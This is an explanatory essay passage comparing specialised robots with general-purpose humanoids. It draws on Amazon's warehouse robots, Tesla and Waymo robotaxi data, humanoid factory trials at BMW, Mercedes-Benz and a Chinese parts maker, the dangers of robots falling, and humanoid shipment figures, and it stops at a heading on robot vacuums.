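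Amazon stopped using Blue Jay in January 2026. According to heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service*, people familiar with the project said it was too complex to manufacture, had problems in operation and cost too much. Amazon describes it as a prototype and is reusing the technology. TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut* says some of its parts will go into a new system called Flex Cell. One hurried prototype is weak evidence against multi-purpose machines, but Blue Jay's reported cost does illustrate why robot hands are harder to combine than phone apps. Replacing three stations with one machine is only worthwhile if that machine costs less than the three stations together.

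Amazon announced in October 2023 that it would test Agility's two-legged robot, Digit, on moving empty totes, the plastic boxes that hold stock inside the warehouse. Moving totes is a good task for an early humanoid because they are light, rigid and much alike. In 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon was testing a humanoid with legs, arms and a head. Amazon still had no large humanoid fleet by October 2026, when Dresser described the company's million robots. The logistics company GXO did use Digit commercially, to move totes at a warehouse in Georgia.

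Meanwhile, Amazon developed STARK, a specialised machine for a similar job. It lifts full totes off a conveyor and puts them on carts. Amazon first tried it in Barcelona and plans to have it at 15 European sites by 2027. Because the totes are uniform, the work is easy for a simpler machine as well as for a humanoid.

Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, called humanoids "technology for technology's sake" in an interview that SpaceDaily carried in November 2025. He said designers should start with a problem, work out what function would solve it, and then choose a form. Brady was defending his own department's strategy. But in another article, Amazon lists humanoids alongside four-legged and wheeled robots as possible forms for machines that both move around and handle objects.

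Moulin (2025) makes a stronger argument in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, although he runs Exotec, which sells specialised warehouse robots. He imagines a humanoid that fetches items as quickly and nimbly as a person and costs less, and argues that an owner who wanted to improve performance further would end up redesigning the process around specialised machines. Kiva's results support him, since most of its gain came from workers no longer having to walk to the items.

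### Buildings and volumes

Most workplaces can't build a new warehouse for their robots, but Kiva's system didn't require one. Wurman and colleagues say a customer needs only "a big enough building". In one trial, the robots spread through doorways into three rooms of a candy warehouse. Kiva could set up two stations in a day and fifty in a few weeks, whereas conventional automation projects usually took one to two years. Amazon's newer robotic arms are harder to fit into existing buildings, but the company plans to install them there too. TechSpot reports that Amazon is moving to Orbital, a modular warehouse system that can suit varying layouts.

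Volume is a more serious obstacle. A warehouse with one-hundredth of the bookseller's trade would handle 1,000 boxes a day. At the same rates, Kiva would cut the daily work from twelve hours to four, saving $80 a day, or $20,000 a year. Kiva's customers usually expected the system to pay for itself in one to three years, so this warehouse could spend at most $60,000. At full speed its single station needs eight robots, which leaves $7,500 for each even if the shelves, software and installation are free. The number of pods might not shrink in proportion to sales, because a warehouse can stock thousands of products and sell few of each. Higher wages would increase the savings, but the eight robots would still stand idle for twenty hours a day.

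Moulin concedes that humanoids might make sense where tasks vary widely and the space is designed for people, provided they become much cheaper and more capable. The concession is more persuasive than his forecast that specialised robots will dominate the next decade, because it goes against his commercial interest. A general robot in the small warehouse would still have to walk to the shelves, but it could spend the rest of the day unloading deliveries, packing boxes and sweeping the floor.

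## The driverless car: rebuilding the machine instead of replacing the driver

A company could automate driving by building a humanoid that sits in the driver's seat, turns the wheel and presses the pedals, or by putting sensors and a computer in the car and connecting them to the steering and brakes. Tesla and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, both took the second approach and now carry passengers in American cities with nobody at the wheel.

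### The robot chauffeur

The economist David Friedman compares his self-driving Tesla with a humanoid robot in a 2026 essay on why anyone would give a robot a human shape. He can imagine a very strong humanoid carrying him on its back as it runs, but thinks a car-shaped body is obviously better for that. A humanoid could also drive his previous car. His Tesla spends most of its time in the carport, but a robot chauffeur could use those hours to garden, cook and babysit. Friedman concludes that a human shape makes some sense for a robot with many jobs, but that a robocab needs no arms or legs.

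Suppose self-driving equipment adds $10,000 to the price of a car and a humanoid robot costs $30,000 (both prices are invented). A household that wants only a driver should buy the equipment. A household that already has a humanoid for housework could teach it to drive and save the $10,000, but the robot couldn't do housework while driving. A humanoid driving a taxi sixteen hours a day would have little time for other work, so a taxi company that chose humanoids over self-driving equipment would pay an extra $20,000 per car for almost no benefit.

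The chauffeur could also drive existing cars without alterations and carry a passenger's suitcase to the door. But it would take up a seat. The largest problem is that it is hypothetical, since nobody yet sells a humanoid that can cook, garden and look after children.

### Why the car was easier to automate

A car needs only two commands, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. Tesla's neural network computes them from the route, the car's speed and video from seven or eight cameras. Thirty seconds of this input comes to roughly two billion tokens, the small pieces of data that the network processes, as Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), explained in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Computing the right commands is still hard to learn because the network must not, for example, learn to brake whenever tree branches shake.

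A humanoid driver would face the same problem and would also have to coordinate its arms and legs to turn the wheel and find the brake. The extra movement would only reproduce the same two commands, and it would add new ways to fail, such as a hand slipping off the wheel.

Sensors are also easier to place on a car. A humanoid with eyes in its head has to turn to look behind it, while Tesla's cameras cover the front, sides and rear at once. Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar is precise to the millimetre and radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo argues that cameras alone aren't enough, while Tesla uses neither lidar nor radar. An owner could fit all these sensors to a car and have a humanoid drive it, but fitting them would already be most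 of the work of making the car drive itself.

Removing the driver also lets designers change the rest of the car, much as factories changed their layouts after adopting electric motors. Tesla started its taxi service with the Model Y, an ordinary family car. Its newer Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Elluswamy says that most trips have a single passenger, so a large vehicle wastes energy. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla also plans a van for larger groups and a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's vehicles are becoming more varied while the driving software stays much the same.

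Brooks quotes Adcock, Figure's founder, describing a choice between millions of types of robot that each do one task and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. This choice leaves out tasks like driving, which people do often enough to justify the cost of a specialised robot, just as Ford sold enough cars to pay for a machine that only milled engine blocks.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and by February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 a week. By late October it served 15 American cities and was preparing to open in London and Tokyo, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, and averaged 3.9 million a week that spring.

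Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human rate from police reports in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32 percent of those crashes are never reported to the police. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the other rows are Waymo's own counts.

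| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. That may explain why rear-end collisions fell least, since a careful car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Three serious crashes is a small number, and luck may have helped. But if Waymo's true rate were high enough to produce nine on average over that distance, it would have only about a 2 percent chance of having three or fewer, and nine would still be 84 percent below the human figure. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, so outsiders can check them. Its cars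 drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), so the results may not hold elsewhere.

Waymo has given much less evidence that it can make money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. These figures include other businesses, so they don't show Waymo's own loss.

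Tesla started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars and now has more than 1,300, according to a tracker based on crowdsourced and public data. By November 2026 its taxis were running in eight cities in Texas and Florida. They also ran in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with supervising drivers, as Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

In one October week, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, declared that it "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the Tesla figure is from its best week, while the Waymo figure is a weekly average for the spring. Nationally, Waymo's weekly average was seven times the 558,000 miles Tesla drove in its best week.

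On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles without saying whether this included supervised ones. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its unsupervised total had passed one million by 3 September. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by December, the fleet would have had to average almost 700,000 a week. Either the fleet grew quickly after October or the total includes supervised miles.

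### From cars to humanoids

If a robot can learn to drive, some of what it learned might be useful to robots that do other things. Tesla makes this claim most strongly. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, in October 2025, Elluswamy said that the company's self-driving technology "transfers most seamlessly" to its humanoid robot, Optimus.

His evidence was a simulator. Tesla's driving network takes in what the cameras see and produces an action. Its engineers trained a second network on the same recordings to generate the video that should come next, given the recent video and an action. When the two networks run in a loop, the car drives through a world made entirely of generated video. Engineers can replay an old mistake, such as passing too close to a person walking a dog, to see whether newer software does better. They can also alter a recorded drive so that another car cuts in.

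Elluswamy then showed generated video of Optimus walking through a Tesla factory. When the engineers changed the action from going straight to turning left or right, the scene changed to match. He said the video came from the same neural network, with some data from Optimus added. He showed similar videos in June 2026.

This is evidence that a simulator built for cars can also predict what a walking robot's cameras will see. But walking to a place is the part of a humanoid's work that most resembles driving. A planner can steer a walking robot by setting its speed and direction, much as it would for a car, and leave the legs to a separate controller. The videos don't show whether driving data helps a robot use its hands. To test that, Tesla could train one network on driving and Optimus data and another on Optimus data alone, then compare them on the same handling task. Elluswamy presented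 no such comparison in either talk.

He describes cars and humanoids as robots that take in a great deal of data and produce few actions. Both produce few actions relative to billions of tokens, but a car has two outputs, while a humanoid has about thirty joints to control, not counting the fingers.

Tesla also can't collect data for Optimus as it does for cars. Customers buy a Tesla because it is useful even when they drive it themselves, and their driving produces training examples. *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids* (ETC Journal, 2026) reports that Musk has acknowledged Tesla can't deploy Optimus robots that don't work in order to collect data. Tesla has instead trained the robots with workers wearing motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets, according to Fortune (2025). If the robots had already learned to use their hands from driving data, Tesla would have had less need for the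 suits.

Waymo's claims are narrower. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model that the company adapts to drive the car, simulate traffic and criticise the driving. Each adapted model is too large for practical use, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. Waymo has also put its system in more than one kind of vehicle. In August 2026 it opened rides in its Ojai vans to everyone in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The vans are good evidence that a driving system can work in different bodies, but they don't show how much retraining it needed.

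Waymo's model includes a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that was trained further on driving data to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A household robot could get the same general knowledge directly from a model like Gemini, without learning anything from a car.

The British company Wayve sells driving software to carmakers, and Nissan has chosen it. In an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes Wayve's approach as reshaping "all of physical AI, including robotics". Nissan's choice suggests that carmakers think one driving system can suit several makes of car. It is weak evidence about robots with hands, because the embodiment gap between cars is small. Cars differ in weight, camera positions and how sharply they turn, but they all need the same two commands.

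### Avoiding contact and controlling it

A car drives well when it touches nothing except the road, but a robot that handles objects has to touch them with the right force.

Suppose a car passes a parked van with a metre to spare. If it is 10 centimetres off its planned path, it still has 90 centimetres, and nothing happens. Now suppose a robot lifts a glass of mass *m* between two fingers. Each finger must press with a force of at least

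*mg* / 2*μ*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures how well the fingers grip the surface. For a 300-gram glass with a *μ* of 0.5, that is about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and *μ* drops to 0.15, the robot needs about 10. If each extra millimetre the fingers close adds 10 newtons, the difference between those two grips is 0.7 millimetres. The glass may look almost the same in both cases, so a network trained to avoid obstacles has had no reason to learn the difference.

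Simulators have the same difficulty. A generated video can show a hand around a glass without recording how hard the hand is squeezing. Voxel51, which sells software for managing visual data, says deformable objects, touch and tasks with a lot of contact are far harder to simulate faithfully than the motion of a vehicle. In an example from Scientific American, a robot reaching into a full gym bag for one shirt can see very little and has to recognise the shirt mostly by feel.

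Cars do depend on contact, because their tyres have to grip the road. But this is a single kind of contact, whereas a hand touches thousands of materials and shapes. Anti-lock brakes have managed much of the problem of tyre grip for decades by sensing when a wheel starts to slip.

Much of the rest could carry over. A humanoid in a kitchen has to notice a toddler and predict where the child will go, much as a car does with a pedestrian. Voxel51 expects the methods for finding rare failures and learning from them to transfer as well, although developers will have to implement them differently for robots. Some mistakes matter less indoors. A robot that drops a sock can try again, so it could start useful work with a success rate that would be unacceptable in a car, provided it stays away from young children.

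For the hands, data from other robot arms is probably more useful than data from cars, but the gripper maker Robotiq points out that this data is closely tied to the kind of hand that produced it.

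## Humanoid robots in car factories

Carmakers were among the first companies to buy industrial robots, and several are now testing humanoids. Specialised machines already do much of the welding and carrying in a car factory, so carmakers are trying humanoids on the jobs in between, which people still do by hand.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure tested two of its Figure 02 walking robots in the body shop, according to Assembly Magazine. The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three at a time on a fixture, which holds the parts in position while ordinary six-axis arms weld them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that over eleven months the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours, and loaded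 more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars.

Figure set three goals. A full cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot should load all three parts correctly, within a tolerance of 5 millimetres, in more than 99 percent of cycles. Nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift. Figure published these goals but not how often the robots met them.

At three parts a cycle, the robots needed 30,000 cycles to load 90,000 parts. Over 1,250 hours, that averages roughly 150 seconds a cycle, nearly twice the target time. Some of those hours may have been spent waiting for the rest of the line, so the robots could have been faster. The 1,250 hours equal only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, because Figure spent part of the eleven months on testing.

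Figure 02's forearm broke down more often than any other part. It had to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space without overheating, and it contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03, and retired the Figure 02 robots.

BMW then gave Figure 03 a different job, which Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* calls *sequencing*. Different versions of a car follow each other down the assembly line, so workers need parts in the same order as the cars. Figure 03 takes unsorted components out of large containers and arranges them in the order needed in a trolley, which an automated train or a small transport robot takes to the line. BMW calls humanoids a complement to its existing automation, a much more modest claim than Figure's founder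 makes for them.

Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told the New York Times in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Speed matters less in sequencing than it did at the welding fixture, because a robot can fill a trolley ahead of time, while a welding line has to wait for its parts.

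### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz is trying Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, on much the same job. Joerg Burzer, the board member responsible for production, says in WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* that it is important to choose "repetitive and hazardous" tasks.

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the Apollo 2 robot used the model on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, to pick loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers. The VLA moved the arms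 and five-fingered hands while a second Gemini model kept track of the whole job.

The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts it counted or how fast the production line ran. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

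If 96 percent means that 24 of every 25 brackets end up in the right place, and the robot handles one every 20 seconds, it would make about seven mistakes an hour. A container of ten brackets would be entirely correct about two-thirds of the time. The success rate doesn't distinguish between a dropped bracket that the robot notices and replaces, which takes a few seconds, and a wrong bracket that reaches the assembly line, which could hold up a worker there.

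David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Universal Robots, considers a system that fails once in a hundred cycles unfit for deployment, according to the company's *Humanoids or purpose-built robots*. Universal Robots sells arms that compete with humanoids, but factories do expect near-perfect reliability from those arms.

Brackets are also fairly easy to handle because they are rigid. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model, running on an Apollo with five-fingered hands, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36 percent at screwing one in and 32 percent at a dustpan task. The new model improves on earlier ones by 30 to 100 percent, depending on the task. But it also controls a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers, so the Mercedes trial doesn't show that the job needs a humanoid.

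Apptronik has since found a larger possible customer in GXO, the logistics company that also used Digit. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that GXO may put up to 1,000 Apollos in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, paying for them as a service. Apptronik has also opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin, Texas, where Apollo 2 robots collect training data for its work with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*).

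### Small batches at a Chinese parts maker

The clearest comparison with human speed comes from Zhaofeng, a car-parts maker in Hangzhou that uses 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) summarises figures from the two companies. The robots take parts such as wheel-hub bearings out of wire bins and place them on finishing machines. This takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and 10 to 15 seconds on some operations for the factory's fixed arms.

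Zhaofeng uses them anyway because some of its export orders are for only 250 to 300 sets, with many types of part and frequent changeovers. Suppose a humanoid takes 35 seconds per part and a fixed arm takes 12. For a batch of 300 parts, the humanoid needs just under three hours and the arm needs one. The humanoid is the better choice if setting up the arm for the new part takes at least two hours longer than setting up the humanoid. For a batch of 30,000 parts, the arm would save about 190 hours, which is longer than any plausible changeover.

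Leju has divided the skill of loading parts into more than 30 modules that people can combine without detailed programming. It says this cuts the time to develop a new application from months to weeks. That is progress, but a humanoid that needs weeks to learn a job can switch quickly only between jobs it has already learned. It can't yet move to a new kind of work with the overnight software update that RethinkX expects.

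The companies report a 98 percent success rate and an output of more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. If the hours are summed across all 15 robots, each robot loaded about one part a minute. If they are hours of factory time, the whole fleet produced about one part a minute, which would mean that each part passed through several robots or that the robots were often idle. Zhaofeng's president says humanoids must approach 15 seconds a cycle before factories adopt them widely, and expects that to take six months to a year.

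### Legs and wheels

Other carmakers and suppliers have announced trials or plans with fewer results. The table draws on Carscoops, Le Fil Robotique, BMW Group, Counterpoint Research (2026) and Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

| Robot | Moves on | Where | Job or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas (Boston Dynamics) | Legs | Hyundai | Planned: organising parts for assembly workers |
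| Optimus (Tesla) | Legs | Tesla | Tesla is making room in a factory to build them |
| Walker S2 (UBTech) | Legs | Chinese production lines | Lifting and carrying loads |
| Agile One (Agile Robots) | Wheels | Audi, Ingolstadt | Laboratory trial: sequencing parts |
| AEON (Hexagon) | Wheels | BMW, Leipzig | Pilot: battery assembly and component making |
| S1 (Galbot) | Wheels | CATL, a battery maker | Tested on production lines |

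Workers at Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, have gone on strike over the robots, according to Carscoops. Tesla recently stopped building two car models in part of its California factory to make space for Optimus. UBTech's customers are mostly car and electronics makers. It delivered about a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026 and has raised its target for the Walker S series that year from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. To meet the new target, it would have to ship about four times as many in the second half as in the first.

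Audi's trial gives an idea of how many robots sequencing might need. Its logistics workers make about a million picks a day. If each robot worked 20 hours a day and took 35 seconds per pick, as at Zhaofeng, Audi would need about 490 robots, or about 210 at 15 seconds per pick. Audi has not published Agile One's speed or error rate.

General Motors is testing arms and hands without legs. Sterling Anderson, its product chief, says hands are useful in factories but "it's not clear that legs are". Half the robots in the table use the same compromise, a human-like upper body on wheels. Legs would matter more on stairs, though Hexagon says AEON can climb them on its wheels.

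### What a human shape is worth in a factory

BMW argues for humanoids by pointing to the limits of its existing robots. BMW Group's *Humanoid robot in Leipzig* describes traditional arms as very precise but fixed in place and restricted to a defined set of tasks. Sequencing is one of the jobs they do badly, because parts vary in shape, packaging and position, and some bend when a robot grips them. A humanoid that can handle this variety could be added to an existing process without redesigning the plant.

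In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon's robotics business, makes the stronger argument that demand moves around a factory, so a company could send a fleet of robots that can each do several jobs wherever work is piling up. Hexagon plans to supply up to 1,000 of its AEON humanoids to the parts maker Schaeffler, across several factories. Even a single job can suit a humanoid if it combines handling and movement. At BMW, AEON picks up a spoiler at one line and carries it about a hundred feet to another.

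This is a good reason to put arms on a mobile base, which can have wheels, as AEON's does. The real test of a general-purpose robot is whether a fleet can move between jobs, but each trial with published numbers has measured only one type of work. When BMW moved from loading metal to sequencing, it also switched to a new robot model, though Figure was retiring the old one anyway.

Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Proponents reply that a robot need not match a person's speed if it can work most of the day. The arithmetic supports them under some conditions. Suppose a humanoid costs $100,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years, so that it costs $8.33 an hour. Suppose also that a technician who earns $40 an hour frees stuck robots and fixes their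 mistakes. This table shows the cost of having humanoids do what a person does in an hour, excluding electricity and spare parts.

| Robot's speed | One technician for ten robots | One technician for two robots |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a worker | $12.33 | $28.33 |
| Half a worker's | $24.67 | $56.67 |

All the prices are invented, but they show why interventions matter as much as speed. A slow robot that seldom needs help costs less than a fast one that needs it often. Robert says Hexagon focuses most on cycle time and human intervention. The companies behind the BMW and Mercedes trials have not published figures for either.

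More complex robots are more likely to need intervention. If each joint has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through a shift without a fault, a six-joint arm gets through 99.4 percent of its shifts. A humanoid with thirty joints plus two hands with 22 degrees of freedom each, like Apollo 2's, gets through about 93 percent. It would break down in about one shift in 14, compared with one in 167 for the arm. The example assumes that all joints are equally reliable, but Figure's experience with its forearms showed that they aren't.

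Batteries also add to the cost. A fixed arm gets its power through a cable, but if a humanoid works for two hours and then charges for one, a factory needs three robots to keep two working, which raises the cost of equipment by half. Walker S2 avoids most of this downtime by changing its own battery, and Figure 03 charges wirelessly.

### Falling over

A walking robot is also dangerous when it falls. Brooks explains that today's humanoids balance differently from people, whose springy legs and tendons store energy from one step and reuse it in the next. The robots are stiff, and their motors correct a stumble by quickly putting a lot of energy into the legs. The legs lose this energy by pushing against the floor if the correction works, but otherwise the robot falls with its metal legs moving fast, and they can badly injure anyone they hit.

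People who have stood beside a small humanoid may underestimate the danger of a large one. Scaling every length of a robot by *s* multiplies its mass by *s*³, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. When a robot of mass *m* falls and its centre of mass drops by a height *h*, it releases energy *mgh*. Because *h* also grows in proportion to *s*, this energy is multiplied by *s*⁴. A 10-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 45 centimetres up releases about 44 joules when it topples, while an 80-kilogram robot twice its height releases about 706, or sixteen times as much.

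Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot that is walking. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he also describes being much too close to an early Digit when it fell. When a reader asked why a falling robot couldn't cut power to its motors, Brooks answered that its limbs would already be moving, "like an axe falling on you", and that the heavy body would come down anyway.

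Ordinary safety rules don't suit these machines well. An arm bolted to the floor can stop when somebody presses the emergency button, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright. Universal Robots says European machinery law already covers humanoids, including requirements for emergency stops and safe power-down. Regulators still lack detailed standards for balance and for what happens when a robot loses it. Writing those standards will take stable technology and years of experience with it, so the company doesn't expect regulation to speed up adoption soon.

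Someone who appears to work for Agility, Digit's maker, replied to Brooks that companies can already keep humanoids in a *work cell*, an area physically separate from people, as they do with many other robots. The person added that people were working to expand the standards, and that a robot able to leave its cell safely was about 24 months away, which would mean late 2027. Brooks told readers not to expect it that soon.

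The work cell solves the immediate safety problem but gives up part of the humanoid's advantage, because the factory has to redesign its plant to fence off an area and keep people out. The factory might then choose a faster machine that can't walk. The humanoid's remaining advantage would be that it could learn a new job in the same cell, which is useful when products change often.

Partly because of the danger, Brooks expects humanoids to get wheels for feet within fifteen years, and later in that period to have one, two or three arms, many with grippers or suction cups, and cameras in unusual places. He expects people to keep calling them humanoids. Agile One, AEON and Galbot's S1 already have wheels, though all three still have two arms.

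### Who buys humanoids

Counterpoint Research estimates that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. AGIBOT, a Chinese maker, shipped about 9,700 and its rival Unitree more than 7,000. More than 60 percent of the robots went into entertainment, data collection and research. About 19 percent went into service jobs, such as guiding visitors, 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics.

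Those shares amount to roughly 2,900 humanoids for manufacturing and 1,100 for logistics. Factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in six months, so the manufacturing humanoids equal about 1 percent of that number. That percentage overstates their use in factories, because some are probably still in trials.

TechNode reports a different total, about 19,100 humanoids, with more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial applications". About 2,400 of the 2,900-robot gap between the two totals comes from the figures for AGIBOT and Unitree, which TechNode puts at about 8,400 and 5,900. The two counts may define "humanoid" differently, or one may include robots that had left the factory but not yet reached a customer.

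The gap between the shares is much larger, and the difference in totals can't explain it. Manufacturing, logistics and service together make up only 37 percent of Counterpoint's figure, so "commercial" in the other count must include thousands of robots that Counterpoint puts under entertainment or data collection. Some of these uses are reasonably called commercial. AGIBOT's X series, for example, is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for performances. But performances are no evidence that humanoids can do factory work, so Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful here.

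Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, with industry and services overtaking entertainment and research as the main source of growth over the next five years. The forecast depends on the trials turning into orders. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told journalists it was "a few-years-away problem". Zhaofeng's robots are doing useful work sooner than Brooks's remark might suggest, but neither company has said whether they make a profit.

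### The volume argument

Huang has also argued that manufacturers can build only three kinds of robot in very large numbers: cars, drones and humanoids. Cars can use existing roads, drones can use the sky, and humanoids can use buildings designed for people. Each could therefore find a huge market without anyone adapting the surroundings. High volume would make the robots cheap, which would attract more buyers.

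Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Scientific American reports that consumers buy tens of millions of robots a year to clean rugs and mow lawns. Amazon has about a million warehouse robots. But the argument is still persuasive for machines that could do many different jobs, because no robot with arms sells in such numbers.

Humanoids might become much cheaper as more are built. Bell estimated that the manufacturing cost of computers falls 10 to 15 percent each time total production doubles. If humanoids followed the same pattern and cost $100,000 each once makers had built 50,000, the cost would fall to between about $34,000 and $50,000 by the time they had built five million, which takes fewer than seven doublings. Five million is about the number of industrial robots in factories today, and industrial arms took more than sixty years to reach it.

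Much of a humanoid's cost is in motors, gears, batteries and computers, which fit other bodies too. A wheeled robot with two arms could use the same arm motors as a walking one, much as ABB's palletiser shared parts with its six-axis arm, and would need no leg motors. If suppliers sell the same components to every maker, growing sales of humanoids would make specialised robots cheaper as well. Higher sales of one body give it a cost advantage only on things specific to that body, such as its frame, assembly line, data and software.

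### The robot in the laboratory

Researchers have settled on Unitree's G1, a small walking humanoid. Counterpoint calls the G1 and AGIBOT's X series the workhorses among small humanoids, and attributes this to their mature software tools and the people who make content with the robots.

Researchers have shared standard robot bodies before. NAO, a small walking humanoid that a French company introduced in 2007, replaced Sony's robot dog Aibo as the standard player in a RoboCup football league. Brooks's former colleagues in Italy started RoboCub, an open-source humanoid of which laboratories around the world have built tens of copies. When every team programs the same robot, differences in results come from the software. A laboratory can also run another group's program without adapting it to a new body, and add its recordings to a shared collection.

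Those benefits grow with each new user. A group that picks an unusual robot gives up the shared programs and data, and may struggle to compare its results with others'. A cheap standard body can therefore attract researchers who would have preferred a different one, and they then tend to study what it does well. Scientific American describes Unitree's humanoids as able to walk, squat, and pick up and move objects. Those tasks are easier to study on them than work that needs great strength or precise finger movements.

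Small humanoids are also quicker and safer to experiment with, because someone can stand next to the robot and catch it when it stumbles. But a controller that lets a small robot fall harmlessly a few times a day would be dangerous in one that weighs as much as an adult. Falls by full-size robots are among the main obstacles to using walking robots around people, and researchers who use a small standard robot have little reason to work on the problem.

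Robots that are popular in laboratories may not be in demand from factories. Unitree's sales have made it consistently profitable, according to Counterpoint, and it has listed its shares in Shanghai. Those sales will help it make small humanoids more cheaply, but a robot that lifts car parts needs bigger motors, a stronger frame and more careful protection for the people nearby.

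## Household robots: the vacuum cleaner and the humanoid

By far the most successful household robot only cleans floors, although the home ought to be the best place for a general-purpose one. Few household chores would keep a specialised robot busy. A household fills its dishwasher about once a day, waters its plants once a week and changes the beds less often than that, whereas Figure's robots at BMW had new metal parts to load every couple of minutes.

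Travis Kalanick started the robotics company Atoms in March 2026. He wants it to make "specialized robots with productive jobs" and does not plan to focus on humanoids, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick launches robotics venture Atoms* (2026). One of its machines, the Bowl Builder, is 19 feet long and fills takeaway orders in commercial kitchens. Atoms says the machine can automate up to 40 percent of the manual work. A kitchen that sells hundreds of bowls a day might keep it busy, but in a home it would fill most of the kitchen and make only four dinners. The Rundown, a robotics newsletter, reports that Atoms plans to put its task-specific machines on a shared wheeled base.

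Ken Goldberg, who co-moderated the IROS debate, is also sceptical of humanoids. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* he says that companies are building them but not putting them to useful work, and that some people will buy them as novelties for the home. But in a 2023 interview reposted by Techsores (2023), he predicted that within a decade people would have affordable home robots that pick up clothes, toys and rubbish and put them in the right bins. Such a robot would be somewhere between a specialist and a generalist, because it would do a single chore but handle thousands of different objects.

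### How a robot vacuum works

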